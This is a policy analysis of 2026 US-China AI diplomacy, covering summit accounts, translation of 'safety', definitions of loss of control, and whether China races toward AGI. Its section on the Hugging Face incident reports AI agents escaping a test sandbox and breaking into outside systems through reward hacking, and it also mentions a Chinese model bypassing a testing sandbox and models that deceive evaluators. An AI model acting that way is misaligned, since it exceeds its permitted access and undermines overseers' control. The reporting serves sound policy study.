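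Accounts differ on what the leaders agreed about AI. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese statement promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Xi had said nearly the same thing in Washington in September, so the Chinese position had not visibly changed.

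Bessent gave the third account on CNBC on 20 November, after returning from China. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), and he presented this as one of the main achievements of the trip. But VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

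Bessent's own wording also shifted during the interview. He began with "any military decisions" and later spoke of not launching a "major military operation" without a human being involved. These are very different promises. Under the first, a drone could not choose its own target. Under the second, a general could order an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to choose theirs. "Involved" is loose as well, because an officer who approves a computer's recommendations every few seconds is involved in a sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, made a related point to VOA. Without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He added that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, which gives it a reason to want those limits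 vague. (The same reason would apply to any army that hopes to win by being quicker.)

The three accounts don't strictly contradict one another. The "joint guardrails" may be the military understanding, and Xi may have agreed to it aloud while his officials kept it out of the statement, much as they left the language about AI risk out of their main announcement in Lima. Or Xi may have repeated his general phrase about human control, and Bessent may have interpreted it as a military commitment. Both governments published the Lima promise, so outsiders could check its wording the same day, but the only evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is Bessent's description. Until Beijing publishes something similar, it is safer to treat the understanding as a report of a conversation than as an agreement.

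Trump's public remarks in Shenzhen make it even harder to guess what guardrails he had in mind. He told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, by which he meant AI in general. He also said that people had to watch the technology and be careful with it. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's. Guardrails between two governments would not have to be global rules, so Trump could want them and still oppose global regulation, but his opposition to anything that would control or stifle AI leaves room for little beyond rules that place no burden on American developers.

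### Whether the November round took place

Chinese-language reports describe the leaders' meeting as separate from the next session of the dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US-China AI dialogue takes the stage"), an article from Taiwan's United Daily News, gives the date of that session as 27 November and says that both governments had confirmed it. Their teams had been settling the agenda and the list of participants in person and online. The date was the day after Thanksgiving, which is unusual but possible for American officials.

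By early December neither government had announced that the session had happened. Officials sometimes meet quietly, so the silence alone is weak evidence that it hadn't, but both governments were reporting other meetings around that time. The Chinese commerce ministry disclosed that the new Board of Trade had first met by video on 13 November, according to Ng. The board's agriculture working group then met for two days in Beijing, and the ministry called the talks candid, in-depth and constructive, according to UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks*. If He Lifeng and Bessent's teams had held a full session on AI less than three weeks before another summit, one of the governments would probably have mentioned it.

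Washington may also not think it owes a session. The White House had promised an "exchange" by November, which the Korea Times took to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said that meeting would advance the dialogue. An American official could therefore regard the promise as kept while a Chinese official was still waiting for the 27th. Most likely, the presidents discussed AI in November and the working-level round was either postponed or held without an announcement. One postponement would not end the dialogue, but so far it has had only one publicly confirmed session, which was part of a trade meeting.

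### Miami in December

The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14–15 December. Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* ("Trump does not expect Putin at the G20 summit in Florida") reports that this would be their fourth meeting since May. Sources told Patrick (2026) in July that the United States had cut down the formal agenda and that the summit would serve mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet (*G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*).

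Neither government has published an AI agenda for Miami. The nearest thing is a speech that Qiu Wenxing, a minister at the Chinese embassy, gave in Washington on 3 December. According to a summary in United Daily News, Qiu hoped that the fourth summit would end the year well and called for 2027 to be a year of implementation. His proposals on trade and travel were concrete: more tariff cuts, more direct flights, and 100,000 American students visiting China over five years. On AI he asked only for closer coordination on safety, which he listed beside nuclear non-proliferation as a global challenge. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the presidents may well spend most of their meeting on that, which would leave little time for AI.

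### The agreed items and the race

The table lists everything that either government has said was agreed or planned in the 2026 AI talks, except the name of the technology.

| Item | Where it is recorded | Bearing on speed, limits or pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI (May) | Chinese announcement; absent from the White House fact sheet | None |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | Both governments' texts | None, though the wording would allow the subject |
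| Incident channel (September) | Both governments' texts | None; it carries warnings about incidents |
| Exchange of testing practices (10 November) | Bessent's prepared remarks, as a plan | None; it creates no duty to test or to wait |
| Cooperation on AI under human control (19 November) | Chinese statement and Xinhua | None stated |
| "Joint guardrails" (19 November) | Trump's spoken remarks | Unknown; he gave no details |
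| Humans involved in military decisions (19 November) | Bessent's television interview | None; it restricts one use of AI |

No item in the table slows or limits frontier development, or commits the two governments to discuss doing so. Only the "joint guardrails" entry is vague enough that it could include such a commitment, but Trump's speech in the same city makes that unlikely.

In early May, officials had three subjects in mind for the talks, and the speed of AI development was not one of them. The first, unexpected behaviour by AI models, led to the incident channel. The second, autonomous military systems, led to an exchange between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, though it is unclear what they said. The third, attacks by non-state groups, has not yet produced a published agreement. The only public sign that anyone has since raised the speed of development is Trump's complaint in September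 that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress.

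## Do Washington and Beijing mean the same thing by AI risk?

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to exchange views on AI's "risks and benefits" without listing any risks. That made agreement easy, but it leaves a problem for any later talks about the race, because a government will consider slowing down only if it thinks doing so would reduce a real danger.

### What each side usually means

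*Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (Geopolitechs, May 2026) is a first-hand account by a participant in Track II talks. The Americans mostly want to discuss frontier models and catastrophes. They ask whether a model could become aware of its own situation, learn to deceive people, or start doing things nobody asked for once it has tools, a memory and access to open networks. The Chinese participants, from both government and industry, focus on existing issues: American chip restrictions, filing models with regulators, content rules, chatbots that imitate people, and copyright in training data.

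Under the filing requirement, a company offering generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and register its system before launch, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also requires chatbots to conform to "socialist values" and to the Communist Party's positions on sensitive subjects, the Yale scholar Karman Lucero wrote in 2024 in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*. A chatbot that gives a forbidden answer about Party history is therefore a safety failure in Beijing but not in Washington, where, Lucero notes, recent Supreme Court decisions may even give such software constitutional protection as speech.

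Job loss is a newer worry in China. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* finds that fear of mass unemployment has risen sharply over two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. The Party also worries about the fear itself, presumably because anxious workers are bad for social stability.

Each side has a reason for its priorities. The Americans told their Chinese counterparts that nobody can wait for a catastrophe before writing rules, and that an accident in the United States would soon reach China. Some of the Chinese experts replied that China has rules for AI while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework, and wondered why Americans kept leading the conversation. If Washington really feared frontier AI, they said, it would start by regulating its own companies instead of racing ahead. The Americans pointed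 to California's law on frontier models and to consumer protection rules. Lucero had reported a similar attitude two years earlier, writing that many Chinese experts saw the dangers of advanced AI as distant, whereas the export controls were already hurting Chinese companies.

Many people don't fit these tendencies. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, one of China's best-known scholars of AI policy, told Pekingnology that loss of control is the most concerning kind of AI risk, ahead of deliberate misuse. An essay from Tsinghua CISS lists biosecurity, terrorism and deepfakes among the dangers that neither country can handle alone. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, says in Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them. Ranking matters a great deal in a negotiation, because two delegations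 that recognize the same risks can still spend a whole day discussing different ones, which is roughly what happened in Geneva.

### One word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists usually separate safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns threats and attacks. Checking whether a model lies is safety work, while stopping spies from stealing it is security work. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, so Xi's official translators had to choose an English word each time he used it in his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The bilingual text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), shows which words they chose.

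| Literal sense of the Chinese | Official English |
|---|---|
| How to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions | "How to ensure security" |
| *Anquan* and controllable | "secure and controllable" |
| Equal weight for development and *anquan* | "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
| *Anquan*, reliable and controllable | "safe, secure and controllable" |
| State *anquan* | "national security" |

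In the fourth row, *anquan* is translated as "safe", while "secure" translates a different Chinese word that means reliable. The third row's translation differs more from the original. Xi gave development and *anquan* equal weight, a standard formula in Chinese policy, but English readers learn only that China cares about safety and security.

China's main document on the dangers of AI, the AI Safety Governance Framework, comes from a national standards committee known as TC260. The Chinese names of the committee and the document both contain the ambiguous word *anquan*, which the official English translates as "Cybersecurity" for the committee and "Safety" for the document. The framework covers hacking, misuse and social harm as well as accidents, a broader scope than an American reader might expect from the word "Safety".

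The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which may explain part of what went wrong in Geneva. When an American diplomat proposes talking about "AI safety", the Chinese side hears a proposal about *anquan*, the same word used for the national security that the United States has cited to justify its chip controls. The Americans remembered the move from runaway AI to export controls as a change of subject, but it would then have been a smaller shift in Chinese. Xi made the same move in Shanghai when, right after promising to keep AI under human control, he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China similarly warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, cloud services and scientific exchange.

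Translation can't be the whole explanation, though. A competent interpreter can specify "accidents" or "attacks" when the difference matters. English speakers also disagree about "safety" despite sharing the word. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that scientists and engineers everywhere are divided over whether, and how soon, powerful AI could threaten humanity.

### Several ways to lose control

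Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has found that Chinese sources define *loss of control* in many different ways, even though the term seems more precise than *anquan*, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In January, Tsinghua University CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) reported that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI and that writers generally treat it as the opposite of control. What counts as loss of control then depends on what "control" means.

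It can mean a lot of things. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, says in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on Xi's speech, that the Chinese term for controllability may refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. Adding the meanings in recent policy documents gives at least five kinds of loss:

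- **Political.** A popular chatbot starts spreading criticism of the Party.
- **Technological dependence.** A Chinese hospital runs on a foreign model, and the supplier switches it off.
- **Operational.** An AI agent deletes a customer's records, and its operator can't stop it in time. Three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk in a policy of May 2026, which calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing such behaviour.
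- **Autonomous.** An AI system acquires resources, copies itself and competes with people for power.
- **Human judgement.** Officials stop thinking for themselves and accept whatever the machine recommends. Arcesati sees this wider concern in an essay that the Party's main theory journal published the day before Xi spoke.

American safety researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean the autonomous kind. Slowing down is the most obvious remedy for that kind, because researchers would need time to learn how to prevent it. Better logs and a working off switch would deal with much of the operational kind, and censors can deal with the political kind without delaying any training runs. If the two presidents signed a statement about preventing loss of control, their officials could carry it out in ways that had almost nothing in common.

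### China Central Television's two principles

On 30 August 2026, three weeks before He Lifeng and Bessent's teams discussed AI in New York, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), published an article titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Officials often use the account to signal policy, according to *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democrats, quotes the article's two principles for the talks from Geopolitechs's English translation.

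The article's first principle is that the two sides must jointly distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress thinks any serious discussion would have to begin with that distinction, using a narrow definition that could be broadened over time. This is sensible for many subjects, since winning a rival's customers is clearly competition and helping a terrorist make a pathogen is clearly a threat.

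A race to superintelligence is harder to classify as either competition or a threat. If an American company trains a model that can do most of the company's own research, it gains a commercial lead, but it may also have started the recursive self-improvement that safety researchers fear most. The two governments would have to discuss the speed of frontier development if they classified it as a threat, but classifying it as competition would exclude the race from the talks by definition. Because they have to agree on the classification, either government could keep the race off the list of threats.

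Washington defends its chip controls as a security measure, while Beijing sees them as a way to hold back a competitor. If the two governments agreed on how to distinguish security from competition, they would also settle which of them was right about the controls. Beijing may want that distinction for this reason as much as for any concern about AI.

The other principle is that rules must bind American companies first. The article argues that before Washington asks China to restrict models and disclose risks, it should investigate companies such as Anthropic, make them publish how their "identification mechanisms" work, and have outsiders audit them. The phrase probably refers to a complaint near the start of the article that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, could send information about users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent. Yuyuan Tantian (2026)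 bases this complaint on a warning from China's industry ministry. The article therefore emphasizes the danger of a product spying on its users today, which the Chinese word *anquan* covers as much as it covers the danger of a runaway superintelligence.

The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has already done most of what this principle requires. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier developers. This assessment is generous, because the audits do not start until 2028, the federal government has kept secret its own scheme for reviewing models, and nobody outside the government seems to know whether it is investigating anyone. A Chinese official could reasonably say that the condition had still not been met. But Chinese officials attended the session in New York on 20 September, so they probably regarded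 the condition as a bargaining position rather than a requirement for meeting.

The think tank also cites a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. If Beijing meant that, the proposal went further than Bessent's later plan to exchange best practices.

### How far China's position has moved

In 2024, according to the Americans in Geneva, Chinese officials treated runaway AI as almost theoretical. Two years later, in Shanghai, Xi himself called for measures "to forestall loss of control". Arcesati identifies this as his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically, though he had used the term in January about future technologies in general. MIRI counts the speech among its promising signals from China. But Arcesati, writing in July, thought it was still unclear whether China's leaders feared what the international safety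 community calls misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. She did notice that Xi had distinguished the dangers inherent in AI from the secondary ones it causes in society, which could be a sign that he was worried about flaws in the models themselves.

TC260's frameworks provide a longer record, because the committee has published one every September since 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes the first two. In 2024, the drafters wrote that they could not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power. In 2025, they added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and they made preventing loss of control one of their principles. According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, that principle concerned risks to human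 survival. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) also saw growing concern in the 2025 version about people abusing open-source models.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface says that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself through recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of its development will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. Zhao adds that the framework names models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and asks developers to check safety during training.

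That is very close to what the Americans brought to the Track II talks. The preface mentions speed, which neither government has publicly put on the agenda.

But the framework is guidance. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a transcript of a state television interview, Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct. Zhao explains that China's binding rules on generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public. A laboratory that kept a powerful model in-house to help build the next one would therefore seem to fall largely outside them. Officials are drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents, but the framework still calls innovation the "first priority" and spends more pages on risks from using AI than on risks inherent in the technology.

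Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, offers a reason in the DigiChina collection to think the shared words may reflect a shared problem. While Chinese models lagged, she writes, officials considered the safety of frontier models a distant matter, and they took it more seriously as their own models approached the frontier. If so, the disagreement between Sullivan and Remler over Geneva has another possible answer, which is that Chinese officials were sincere in 2024 and have since changed their minds because their own laboratories now develop models that could be dangerous. Lu also leaves open that the change is opportunistic, since a country that wants to lead global AI governance has to sound concerned about the risks that worry other countries. TC260's version 3.0, a technical document for Chinese companies, is better evidence of real concern than a speech to foreign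 guests, though TC260 published it in English too.

A stronger reason to doubt that Washington and Beijing mean the same thing is that they can agree AI might escape human control and still disagree about whose AI is dangerous. The day before TC260 released the framework, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in a government outlet that American models such as Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said she thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. Xi told his Shanghai audience that he wanted AI, like a fine horse, to gallop "with both speed and stability", and if he believes China can have both, he has no reason to slow down.

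Some Chinese officials may also feel better protected than they are. Gary Rieschel, a venture capitalist, told the Wall Street Journal that officials he met in Beijing expected the Great Firewall to fend off intrusions by AI. The firewall blocks foreign websites and unwelcome content, but it offers little defence against an AI agent that looks for flaws in software such as a power company's.

### Washington has no single definition either

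Americans mean several different things by AI risk. On 13 September Trump played down calls to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", so for him the main risk is losing. The day before, Amodei had warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Bessent talks about agents that nobody controls and non-state groups with dangerous tools. Earlier in September, the FBI and two other security agencies had accused Chinese developers of maliciously copying American models. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more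 than 10%.

Amodei and Hubinger don't speak for the US government, but Beijing hears them as part of the same American argument and has answered Amodei through its foreign ministry. The disagreement matters because each definition of AI risk implies a different approach to the race. If Trump is right, slowing down creates the danger. Hubinger's estimate, if roughly right, is a strong reason to slow down, whoever is ahead. Amodei has both fears, so he wants a slowdown that includes China and preserves the American lead. Better monitoring and tighter access would address most of Bessent's concerns, however fast AI develops.

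### The Hugging Face incident under each definition

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to complete their task. This is a useful case because it really happened and nobody disputes the outline.

Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that OpenAI identified "reward hacking" as a main cause, where an agent finds an unintended way to score well instead of doing what its makers wanted. In his classic example, a 2016 OpenAI experiment, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets over and over, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

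| Meaning of AI risk | What the break-in would be | A warning to the other government? |
|---|---|---|
| American Track II experts: loss of control | A clear case, on a small scale | Yes; they want countries to share such information early |
| Bessent: uncontrollable agents and non-state attackers | An uncontrollable agent, but no hostile group | Probably, if officials judged it serious |
| Trump: losing the race | An embarrassment for a leading American company | No |
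| China's May policy: operational loss of control | Agent behaviour that the developer failed to block | None stated; the duties fall on the developer |
| China's filing and content rules | Outside the rules; OpenAI was not offering the agents to the Chinese public | No |
| Chen: American models as a threat to infrastructure | Proof of what American models can do | Yes, from Washington |
| CCTV's principles | A "genuine security threat", if both sides agreed | Unclear; Washington should first investigate OpenAI |

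Most of the entries treat the break-in as a real danger, and on this narrow point the two governments use nearly the same language. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety limits and attack outside production systems, a description that could also summarise what happened at Hugging Face.

Whether anyone should have warned Beijing is a separate question. The victim was in the United States, and no Chinese system is known to have been harmed. China still had an indirect interest, since about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China. An intruder who tampered with those models could have harmed users of Chinese models worldwide. None of the definitions settles whether such an interest warrants a warning, and the incident channel has no published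 threshold for one.

A warning from China to the United States seems less likely. Colville notes that China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents require companies to report serious ones to the authorities but not to the public. Trivium China suggests, based on Beijing's handling of COVID-19, that it would sooner close itself off than share what had happened. A serious incident involving a Chinese model is a realistic possibility. The Straits Times reports that in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

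Even if the two governments shared all their information, they might not reach the same conclusion. Hugging Face found the more restricted American models less useful for investigating the break-in, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A Chinese official could cite this as a reason to favor open models, which defenders can run and inspect themselves, and cite the break-in as a reason to regulate OpenAI. The Center for American Progress sees the break-in as a reason to consider pacing frontier development. It wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the incident, take questions, and then ask outright whether China would discuss slowing down. The briefing would have made sense to almost everyone in the table, but the request would have seemed a natural next step only to people who thought that the next escape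 might be much worse and that their own country's laboratories might cause it.

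## Is China racing to superintelligence, or pursuing a different goal?

Many specialists on China think the country isn't racing to superintelligence, or is in a different race, so asking Chinese officials whether they would slow down may rest on a false assumption. This complicates diplomacy, because a government that denies being in a race has little reason to negotiate an end to one, and can ask why the country that is racing doesn't just stop. The Los Angeles Times asked in May 2026: if only the Americans are seeking to cross the threshold to AGI, who is responsible for stopping it?

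Most published arguments are about AGI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. A country that isn't trying to reach AGI is presumably not trying to reach superintelligence either.

### The case for a different goal

The main evidence is AI Plus, a policy that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in August 2025. It promotes the use of AI in six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's well-being, government, and global cooperation. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), the penetration rate of AI agents and "new-generation intelligent terminals" (devices such as phones and cars) should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035, in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

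These are targets for diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. Officials could meet them with phones, cars and office software that run on last year's AI models. The State Council's policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, also encourages research on several paths to better AI, along with more computing power and a flourishing open-source ecosystem.

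Harvard D3, a research institute, describes an example of diffusion in the city of Liuzhou. The city government invested 200 million yuan in UBTECH, a Shenzhen robot maker, to help bring the company's robots into the local car industry's supply chains. This doesn't require AGI, and the city can tell fairly soon whether it worked.

Scott Kennedy, who advises the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington on Chinese business, told the Los Angeles Times that "The Chinese believe there is no single race, but multiple races." He said the United States concentrates on AGI while China puts AI into factories, humanoid robots and connected devices. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly describes races for efficiency, adoption and integration with physical machines in a commentary summarised in UDLAP's *China is running multiple AI races* (2026). In May 2026, Sullivan thought Chinese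 officials were still less "AGI-pilled" than Americans, meaning less convinced that AGI is coming.

Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, reports what an AI expert from a leading Chinese university told a meeting in Tokyo that December. The expert said that hundreds of small and medium-sized companies are competing to build things with immediate benefits, and that some people in China are interested in AGI, but the idea drives neither Party policy nor the investments of entrepreneurs and local governments. Gregory Kulacki, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, doesn't name the expert. He dislikes the race narrative, so he had reason to welcome this account, but he adds that the big Chinese companies are also pursuing AGI.

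Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, had made this argument at more length in The Wire China in September 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. They added that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target and that there was no sign of a "Manhattan-type" crash programme to build it. They concluded that American companies were racing one another and using fear of Chinese AGI to justify it.

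That was a good description of the evidence at the time, but the article is more than a year old. It predates Claude Mythos, the clearest statements of intent from Chinese laboratories, and the Chinese framework that warns of recursive self-improvement.

### What the laboratories say they want

In May 2026 DeepSeek, China's best-known AI startup, completed its first outside fundraising, worth 50 billion yuan, with 40% coming from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, published a translation of an unofficial record of Liang's four-hour meeting with investors. Liang has not confirmed the record. State-owned Yicai also reported on it, and The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* repeats Yicai's summary that Liang puts long-term work on AGI ahead of maximising profit.

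If the record is accurate, Liang is about as convinced that AGI is coming as anyone in San Francisco, and he is trying to bring about recursive self-improvement. He told investors that each new DeepSeek model should first be useful to DeepSeek, by helping to build the next version faster. "We are now quite certain that we need AI to help us build AGI," he said. For now, the AI works only together with people. He did not expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, but he thought progress might become non-linear once AI was speeding up AI research. He saw no limit yet to the gains from larger language models.

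Liang was raising money, which gave him an incentive to sound grand. But he also told his investors several unflattering things, including that his company couldn't afford the high-quality training data that American rivals buy and that half of its core researchers were labelling data. He would probably have left those out if he only wanted to impress.

In July 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), sent his staff a letter about "Touch High", a new plan to put AGI research ahead of quick commercial returns. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. His four technical priorities include "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance" (TechNode, 2026). He also calls research into how models reach their decisions a major direction for safety work, so he seems to think AGI is dangerous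 as well as worth pursuing.

His own chief executive, Zhang Peng, had been more cautious the year before. Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025) reports Zhang saying that superintelligence might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects. An AI like that would fall short of superintelligence.

None of this shows what the Chinese government wants. Liang insisted that DeepSeek had to support itself because "the government won't give me a single cent". Yet Fortune (2026) reports that the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, one of Beijing's main vehicles for investing in the sector, backed DeepSeek's fundraising. Both statements can be true, since an investor, unlike the giver of a subsidy, expects a return. Still, a state fund has invested in a company whose declared purpose is AGI.

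*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, goes much further. It argues that Beijing has two inseparable aims, making breakthroughs at the frontier and spreading AI through the economy, and that each supports the other. Its evidence includes a June 2025 meeting at China's industry ministry and the AI Plus policy, which has also been cited as evidence that China is not pursuing AGI.

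In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian complains that Americans often mistake a Chinese ambition for an achievement, typically because they have read it in a central policy document. Her caution applies to the 90% target as much as to anything Beijing has written about frontier models. A plan is decent evidence of the goals officials want to be seen as having, but weaker evidence of where the chips and money go.

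The goals of diffusion and AGI may also overlap. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a Chinese school of thought which holds that general intelligence will come from machines that act in the physical world and learn from the results. Liang also expected his company to end up at "embodied" AI, with robots helping to develop the next robots. On this theory, the machines in Liuzhou's supply chains are a product now, and their experience could also help build something far more general.

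### Unwilling or unable?

According to Remler, China trails because it cannot get ahead. He told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". Chinese executives had been saying something similar before Mythos appeared. *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (Du, 2026) reports that speakers at a Tsinghua University summit in January 2026 warned that the gap with the best American systems remained wide and could grow.

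They had good reason to be pessimistic. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, largely because of export controls. Chinese companies also have less money. Sheehan pointed out in May that OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, while the leading Chinese AI companies on the stock market were worth about $20 billion. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, and Qian notes that DeepSeek had about one-twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that the contrast between AGI and diffusion is real but obscures differences in how much capital each country can raise. Some laboratories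 may emphasize applications such as robots because they can't afford to train frontier models.

Some people in Washington suspect that China is hiding an AGI programme. Sheehan described a community so sure of AGI's importance that its members cannot believe China isn't pursuing it too, and they wonder whether the talk of applications is a "fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". He did not endorse the suspicion, and the Los Angeles Times reports that most insiders take Beijing's guidance to its companies at face value. Published sources can't rule out a secret programme, but it would need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which China's known laboratories are already desperate for, and researchers whose former colleagues would notice that they had gone quiet.

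China's lag alone doesn't show whether it doesn't want to race to superintelligence or can't yet, because it would be behind in either case. The best test would be a sudden increase in China's supply of good AI chips. If Huawei doubled its output next year, it would support Kennedy's view if the extra chips went mostly to hospitals, factories and cheap chatbots, and Remler's if they went to a single enormous training run.

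How China allocates its scarce chips is a smaller test of its goals that is available now. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Chinese state has directed computing power towards specific applications instead of the broad effort that more general models would need. Liang complained to his investors that China has far too many companies building basic models, all doing the same thing, whereas America's resources are concentrated in about three. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have merged some of those companies by now. An official deadline for a capability rather than for adoption, such as a date by which AI should do the work of a research laboratory, would suggest that China is racing, as would state funding conditional on pursuing AGI, but neither has surfaced.

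The timing of model releases is a less reliable guide to a laboratory's goals. A developer pursuing recursive self-improvement might keep a strong model in-house for months to speed up its own research, and ChinaTalk finds that Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. But a company short of money and attention has to release what it has, whatever its long-term goal.

The two explanations most plausibly apply to different people. Liang and Tang want AGI but cannot yet get there first. The central government wants strong models, technological independence and economic growth, and has not visibly organised the country around AGI. If an American negotiator accuses the Chinese government of racing, its denial will probably be sincere, but it will not settle much, because DeepSeek and Z.ai can keep pursuing AGI without a national plan. A competitor a few months behind is also enough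 to keep the leader racing, even if it does not aim to be first.

### How far behind is China?

The US government's most recent general estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the American frontier on a suite of benchmarks (CAISI, 2026).

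To estimate how many months a Chinese model lags behind American ones, testers first give many models many tasks and use the pattern of successes to estimate how hard each task is and how able each model is. On the scale in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report by the British and American government testers, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model that had an even chance of solving a task would then solve it ten times out of eleven. The testers then look for the date when American models had reached the Chinese model's level.

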